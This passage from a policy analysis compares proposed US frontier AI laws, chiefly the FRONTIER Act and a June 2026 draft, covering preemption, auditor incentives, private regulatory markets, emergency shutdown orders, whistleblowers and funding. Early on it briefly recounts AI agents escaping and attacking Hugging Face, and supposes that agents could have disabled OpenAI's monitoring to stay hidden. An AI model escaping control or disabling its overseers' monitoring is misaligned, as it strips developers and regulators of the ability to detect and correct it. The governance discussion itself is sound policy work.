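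That prediction is most likely to hold for issues voters can see. A new data centre affects a town's water, noise and electricity bills. Far fewer people will follow whether a law counts an AI agent's escape as a reportable incident if nobody is injured. Political debate could therefore centre on data centres and chatbots, and legislators might satisfy most voters by acting on those while neglecting the definitions that determine what frontier developers must disclose.

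Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, is also unreliable for accidents inside a developer. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack and told OpenAI. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems and disabled its monitoring, no outsider would have had anything to report.

### What breaks tolerance?

Disasters end this tolerance fastest. The Deepwater Horizon explosion led the agency to issue a rule within six months, 19 years after first proposing it. But people had to die first, and officials writing rules after a disaster naturally concentrate on preventing the same one from happening again.

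Exposure involves fewer deaths, but the whistleblower may suffer severely. Rannazzisi lost his post two years before the public heard his story, and Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 to avoid prosecution. Publicity also fades. Journalists made the opioid law notorious for a few weeks, but that wasn't long enough to get it repealed.

US states and cities can sue without the support of either party's leaders in Congress. Their lawsuits made opioid distributors pay, but only after years of deaths. An expiry date can end both parties' tolerance of an abuse sooner by forcing legislators to vote, as Section 702's did. Reformers won nothing when Congress renewed the law in 2012, but they got some concessions in 2018 and 2024. An expiry date also creates a risk of losing a useful power by accident. Congress let Section 702 expire over a quarrel about one appointment, although the government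 credits it with contributing to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefings.

Official audits exposed these problems before the disasters. Inspectors general reported the gifts from oil companies 19 months before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and they reported the FAA's weak supervision seven years before the first 737 MAX crash. The inspectors could publish their findings and recommend changes, but they couldn't make either party act on them.

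## Which designs withstand capture and changes of party?

The inspectors general who warned about offshore drilling and aircraft certification couldn't make anyone act on those warnings. A law that relies on one official has a similar weakness, because the official may sympathise with the industry, answer to a president who dislikes the law, or have nothing to gain by enforcing it. So a good way to test a design is to suppose that the agency in charge does nothing, then ask which duties would still bind companies and who else could enforce them.

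Two federal proposals are detailed enough to test this way. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In July they introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and in November Trahan announced changes to it. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

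### If the agency does nothing

The FRONTIER Act would require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside firm every year to check that they do. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. These duties would begin a year after the law passed, even if the Commerce Department had written no rules.

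The stricter checks would be easier to stall. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, which is harder than judging whether they follow their own plans. This duty would begin only a year after a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security had licensed the first such organisation, so an appointee who disliked the system could delay it by licensing nobody. The bill sets a 180-day deadline for the licensing rules, but the federal cyber-reporting rule missed its statutory deadline by more than a year.

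Congress could prevent this with a default. For example, if the Under Secretary had licensed nobody within a year, developers would have to hire a firm that met qualifications listed in the statute. The wrong default can make matters worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would make testing by CAISI, the federal testing centre, compulsory but let developers release a model if CAISI didn't finish in time. A president could defeat that requirement by cutting CAISI's staff, without repealing anything.

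The FRONTIER Act would also let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers are covered, but not lower them. The official would have to publish reasons and keep covering developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but a lenient appointee could still exempt some companies. Even a strict appointee couldn't add any, so if better training methods made dangerous models possible with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

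Definitions written into a statute are much harder for an appointee to weaken. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have found it harder under this definition than under California's SB 53 to argue that the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable. But a statute preserves bad choices too. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from lawful activity by the federal government, an exemption that both parties might find convenient to keep.

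Fixed duties therefore protect best against a change of party. They protect less against capture, because companies can lobby Congress while it writes the statute.

### Who else can enforce the law?

The FRONTIER Act would let US state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day. The president can't dismiss these officials, and voters don't replace them all at once. Their offices can still change parties. Democrats gained the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

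However, the bill gives the US Justice Department priority. If the department sued over the same violations as a state attorney general, the court would have to pause the state's case, which could resume only if the federal one was dismissed without a binding resolution on the merits. A Justice Department friendly to a developer could therefore file its own suit and settle on lenient terms. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* noted the same problem in the June draft. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the state attorney general continue unless a judge found the federal case adequate.

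Letting members of the public sue would go further, because they could bring cases that the agency declined. Citizen suits are especially useful when both parties tolerate violations, because a plaintiff needs neither party's approval. The FRONTIER Act doesn't let the public sue developers that break its reporting rules. Competitors could use such a right to harass developers, and it would do little about violations that outsiders never discover.

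Several regulators with overlapping powers are less likely to miss a violation than one. Suppose a federal agency, California and New York each have a 40% chance of ignoring it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three ignore it is

0.40 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 6.4%.

The real chance would probably be higher, because all three would rely on information from the same developer. An incident the developer hid from one regulator would probably stay hidden from the others.

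Overlap also works poorly if the regulators have the same boss. The AI Kill Switch Act, proposed by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. But Homeland Security and Commerce both answer to the president, so overlap between them protects less against the result of one election than overlap between California and a federal agency.

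### A floor or a ceiling?

The June draft would have barred US states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. It would have displaced the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call described in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft turned the current floor into a federal ceiling. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought that preempting state laws made it harmful overall.

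The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ceiling on state rules to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. US states could not have imposed "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. They could arguably still have banned the release of dangerous models, but they couldn't have demanded the reports and audits needed to identify them.

Trahan's November 19 summary replaced this with a federal minimum, so more protective US state laws would remain in force. Ten days later, she still hadn't released the revised text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

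The change would matter a great deal if a later president stopped enforcing the federal law, because California could still enforce its own stricter rules. California may soon have more of these rules. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that California's recommendations of November 18 call for baseline safety standards set by the state itself.

It isn't always obvious which law protects people more. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation will be $3 million, while the FRONTIER Act's is $1 million a day, so New York's law is stricter for a violation that lasts one day and the federal bill is stricter for one that lasts ten. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is stricter. Courts would be a safer choice than the Commerce Department,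 because a president could use the department's decisions to remove stricter state laws under a federal law meant only to set a minimum standard.

Industry prefers a single national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent laws are hardest on small businesses. That is a fair concern about AI law in general but a weak one about frontier laws, which put most of their duties on very large companies. His group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about productivity and how fast businesses adopt AI.

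A floor can't protect US states from political pressure. In February 2026 the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill written by a Republican, Doug Fiefia. The bill had passed a Utah House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

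Outside auditors can give a regulator information that it lacks the staff to gather, but an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

Suppose an auditor makes $10 million a year in profit from one developer. If it reports a serious failing, there is a 40% chance that the developer will hire someone else next year. The expected cost of honesty is

0.40 × $10 million = $4 million.

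If it hides the failing, assume a 5% chance that the government finds out and takes away its licence, which would cost it $30 million. The expected cost of leniency is

0.05 × $30 million = $1.5 million.

The auditor does better by keeping quiet. The government could change this by raising the chance of discovery above about 13%. It could also appoint the auditor, so the developer couldn't punish an honest auditor by hiring a rival.

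The FRONTIER Act partly protects the yearly audit from the developer's influence. The developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor and may choose a different one the following year, so an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to give a favorable result. The developer can also restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises, which protects its secrets but makes their work harder to check.

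The rules for licensed verification organisations are stronger. These organisations must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will respond. The bill penalises developers for failing to respond but doesn't directly penalise them for refusing to make the recommended changes, although later regulations could require those changes.

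The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. If a second organisation rechecked one assessment in five and always caught a hidden failing, the expected cost of leniency in the example would rise to $6 million, making honesty more profitable. The Under Secretary should choose the assessments at random, since an appointee who chose them personally could spare some companies and harass others. Governments can also test rules like these before relying on them. Duflo and others ran such a test in a 2013 field experiment on auditor assignment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

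Private auditors may not be necessary. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent of the companies. But they would not be independent of the president, as CAISI's changes of leadership in 2026 suggest.

The safest arrangement would probably split these roles. An official body would assign private auditors at random from a list of qualified firms and pay them from a compulsory levy on developers. A second auditor would recheck some of their work. A developer couldn't dismiss a strict auditor, and a new president couldn't stop the checks by cutting one agency's staff. Congress would still have to write the assignment rule into statute, or an appointee could fill the list with lenient firms.

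California's SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator, so evaluators have to worry that a reputation for strictness will leave them with no customers. The state's criteria for evaluators could restrict conflicts of interest, but they can't create demand for strict evaluators.

Amodei's legislative outline of November 30 would put independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They would see much more than a visiting auditor, but they would work beside the developer's staff every day and might come to share the staff's outlook, which is how cultural capture is thought to happen. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk.

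### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose giving private bodies a larger role in regulation. They argue that governments currently struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, but that leaving the requirements to industry lets unelected people decide how much risk the public should bear.

Hadfield and Clark propose that government set the outcomes it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes. Companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, whereas developers could decline to join the scheme Ball proposed. The private regulators would write detailed requirements, monitor companies and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to make the regulators invest in better tools, including AI systems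 that check other AI systems.

A private regulator might withstand a change of party better than an agency, because a new president can't replace its staff. It could also hold licences in several jurisdictions, so its methods and experience would survive if one government lost interest. But government would still set the goals and grant the licences. A president who wanted weak regulation could lower the goals and loosen the licensing requirements, and companies could lobby for both changes.

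Regulators are also hard to judge by outcomes when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% under a careless regulator and 1% under a good one. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 90% under the careless regulator and 95% under the good one. The government could learn almost nothing from a clean record about which kind of regulator it had licensed. It would have to judge regulators' methods instead, which requires the technical knowledge it had hoped to get from them.

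Companies could also choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark want government to audit private regulators and set rules that preserve their integrity. They accept that this approach won't suit every situation. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in this market, so he has an interest in its design.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how government should pay private regulators. In its model, a regulator first decides whether to spend money on good inspection. AI companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely. Unsafe companies work faster and are more likely to win the market, but they risk a disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down. Over time, companies and regulators copy the most successful strategies.

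One way to pay regulators is a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. Suppose good inspection costs $1 million more per company than careless inspection, the bounty is $2 million, and companies behave safely only when the inspection is good. A good regulator then catches nobody and loses $1 million per company. A careless regulator catches nobody either, but it doesn't spend the extra $1 million. Regulators will therefore choose to be careless, so companies will choose to be unsafe.

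Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay regulators every time unless government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. With the same numbers, a good regulator receives $2 million, spends $1 million and keeps $1 million. A careless regulator gets nothing if government discovers its failure.

However, government has to discover the failure. If it did so only 30% of the time, the careless regulator would expect

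0.70 × $2 million = $1.4 million,

which is more than the good regulator keeps. In this example, government would have to discover more than half of the failures. Bova and colleagues themselves warn that regulatory markets need a government that can monitor AI companies well, so the market can't replace a competent agency.

In the model, regulatory markets balanced safety against excessive restriction better than direct government regulation did when the risks were uncertain. But the model assumes that the government sets the payments from outside the game and is strong enough to make companies use a regulator. Companies can't lobby that government or offer a regulator's staff better jobs. The model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, whereas a real market would have a handful of developers, and a regulator that lost one of them might lose a fifth of its business. The result is a good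 argument against bounties but provides little evidence about capture.

The FRONTIER Act contains something like vigilant incentives. A verification organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had reported the failing and recommended a good enough remedy. But the Under Secretary would decide whether to revoke the licence. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed organisation only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and a business ruined by a cyberattack couldn't sue it at all. Careless auditors would therefore have little to fear if the Under Secretary was lenient.

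### Comparing the federal bills

The table compares the June draft with the FRONTIER Act. Details of the June draft come mainly from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and two summaries by Trahan's office, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* and *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
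| Preemption | Three-year ban on US state laws about AI development | Ceiling on three subjects as introduced; a floor under Trahan's November plan |
| Choice of evaluators | Developers hire licensed auditors, who check them every six months | Developers hire a yearly auditor; the largest must also hire a licensed verification organisation |
| Corrective orders | Court injunctions | Court injunctions, and emergency orders from the commerce secretary |
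| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Expiry | Audit and transparency duties end after three years | None |
| Head of the office | CAISI director, chosen by the commerce secretary | Under Secretary for AI Security, chosen by the commerce secretary |

Another bipartisan group of representatives published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline has no legal wording, so nobody can yet say how well the act would withstand a hostile administration.

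The FRONTIER Act's biggest addition is emergency orders, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and notify Congress of any order within three days.

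This would also become the only lawful way for the president or any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as they apparently did in summer 2026 without a published standard. The clause is a valuable protection against arbitrary power. But the secretary would never have to issue an order, so the power would have no effect under a secretary who didn't want to use it.

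### Money, whistleblowers and public records

Presidents and Congress can weaken an agency by cutting its funding, as they did to the EPA under Reagan. The June draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its reported current budget, but Congress would then have had to renew the funding. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to pay fees, but these cover only the cost of running a register of companies.

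A permanent levy would be safer. If five developers split a budget of $100 million a year, each would pay $20 million, or about 0.03% of the revenue of a company that earns $60 billion. Charter fees would fund Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed AI authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). However, an agency that relies on fees might be lenient to avoid driving away the companies that fund it. Developers couldn't bargain over a levy fixed by statute, but Congress would lose its easiest way to discipline an agency that performed badly.

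Money doesn't help if the agency never hears about violations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's protections for employees who report them. The bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it doesn't stop a developer from firing an employee who does so. This omission should be easy to correct. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that whistleblower protections might get enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

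Whistleblowers help against capture, changes of party and neglect by both parties because they can go to a US state, a journalist or Congress if the agency ignores them. But they can't force any of these to act, and employees may not recognise a violation or may fear for their careers even with legal protection.

Public records let outsiders see whether an agency is acting on what it knows. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish redacted audit reports, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. But the government's yearly incident report would combine incidents and leave out companies' names, so voters couldn't tell whether one developer kept having accidents. The bill also exempts the verification organisations' reports to government from freedom of information requests.

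It doesn't require officials to publish their meetings with developers either. A list of meetings, with any draft wording that companies submitted, would supply much of the evidence missing from the accusations of capture over SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. Some details of incidents have to stay secret because they could help attackers, but the government could still release the company's name, the date and the type of failure.

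### What can Congress still protect?

Since *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't stop a president from dismissing the head of an AI regulator, but it can still make appointments harder by requiring the Senate's consent. Both House proposals instead let the commerce secretary choose the head of the office alone. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's office in a single line of its definitions. A new administration could badly damage an office with so little of its structure in law.

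Congress can also set deadlines that courts enforce, require the agency to publish reasons for its decisions, and give US states and private citizens the right to sue. These measures still apply if the agency's head loses the job. They can slow a president down and make inaction visible, though a court order to write a rule doesn't guarantee that the rule will be good.

The EU is less exposed to a single election, because changing the AI Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. A new leader in one country can't cancel it on their first day in office, the way Trump cancelled Biden's order. But this structure doesn't obviously protect the Act from industry influence. The Commission, which enforces the Act, also has to consider European competitiveness and relations with Washington, and it proposed the Omnibus delay without any change of party.

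### The cost of insulation

Every protection against a bad president also restricts a good one. If Congress makes an agency hard to control, voters will struggle to correct it when it becomes too strict, too lenient or otherwise mistaken. Companies may also influence the insulated officials, as the case of the lumber industry's ally at the FTC showed in 1933.

An expiry date forces Congress to review the law. But if Congress had passed the June draft in early 2027, its main duties would have expired in early 2030, about a year after the next president took office. Developers might have delayed expensive safety work in the hope that Congress wouldn't renew the duties. A compulsory public review after three years, with the duties staying in force unless Congress repealed them, would keep most of the benefit without giving developers an expiry date to wait for.

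Reporting duties, audits and public records should be hard for a new administration to stop, while shutdown orders should be easy to challenge. A mistaken demand for an incident report wastes some of a company's staff time, but a mistaken order to shut down a model could cost billions of dollars. A president could also use a shutdown order to punish a critic.

The FRONTIER Act partly gets this backwards. Its licensed audits wouldn't begin until an appointee issued a licence, and no court could review a provisional shutdown order, except on constitutional grounds, until the commerce secretary had issued a final one. A developer that earned $5 billion a month from the model could lose $7.5 billion in 45 days. It would get a hearing before then, but the secretary would hold it. Congress could let a judge review the evidence within days while the order stayed in force.

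The ratings below are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Design | Against capture | Against a change of party | Against bipartisan tolerance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties fixed in statute | Some help, if industry didn't write them | Strong | Weak: exemptions last too | Slow to update |
| Suits by US state attorneys general | Good | Strong, unless a federal suit can block them | Good | Uneven enforcement |
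| Suits by citizens | Good | Strong | Strong, if violations are public | Harassing lawsuits |
| Federal floor | Good | Strong | Some help | Differing rules |
| Overlapping regulators | Good, if they have separate sources of information | Strong, if they have different bosses | Some help | Duplicated work |
| Funding by a fixed levy | Some help | Good | Weak | Less control by Congress |
| Whistleblower protection | Good | Some help | Good | Leaks and mistaken reports |
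| Public records of meetings and incidents | Good | Some help | Good | Some risk to security |
| Auditors assigned at random and paid from a levy | Strong | Good, if the statute fixes the method | Some help | Companies can't choose the best specialist |
| Competing private regulators | Weak if companies choose them | Some help | Weak | Government must still check the checkers |
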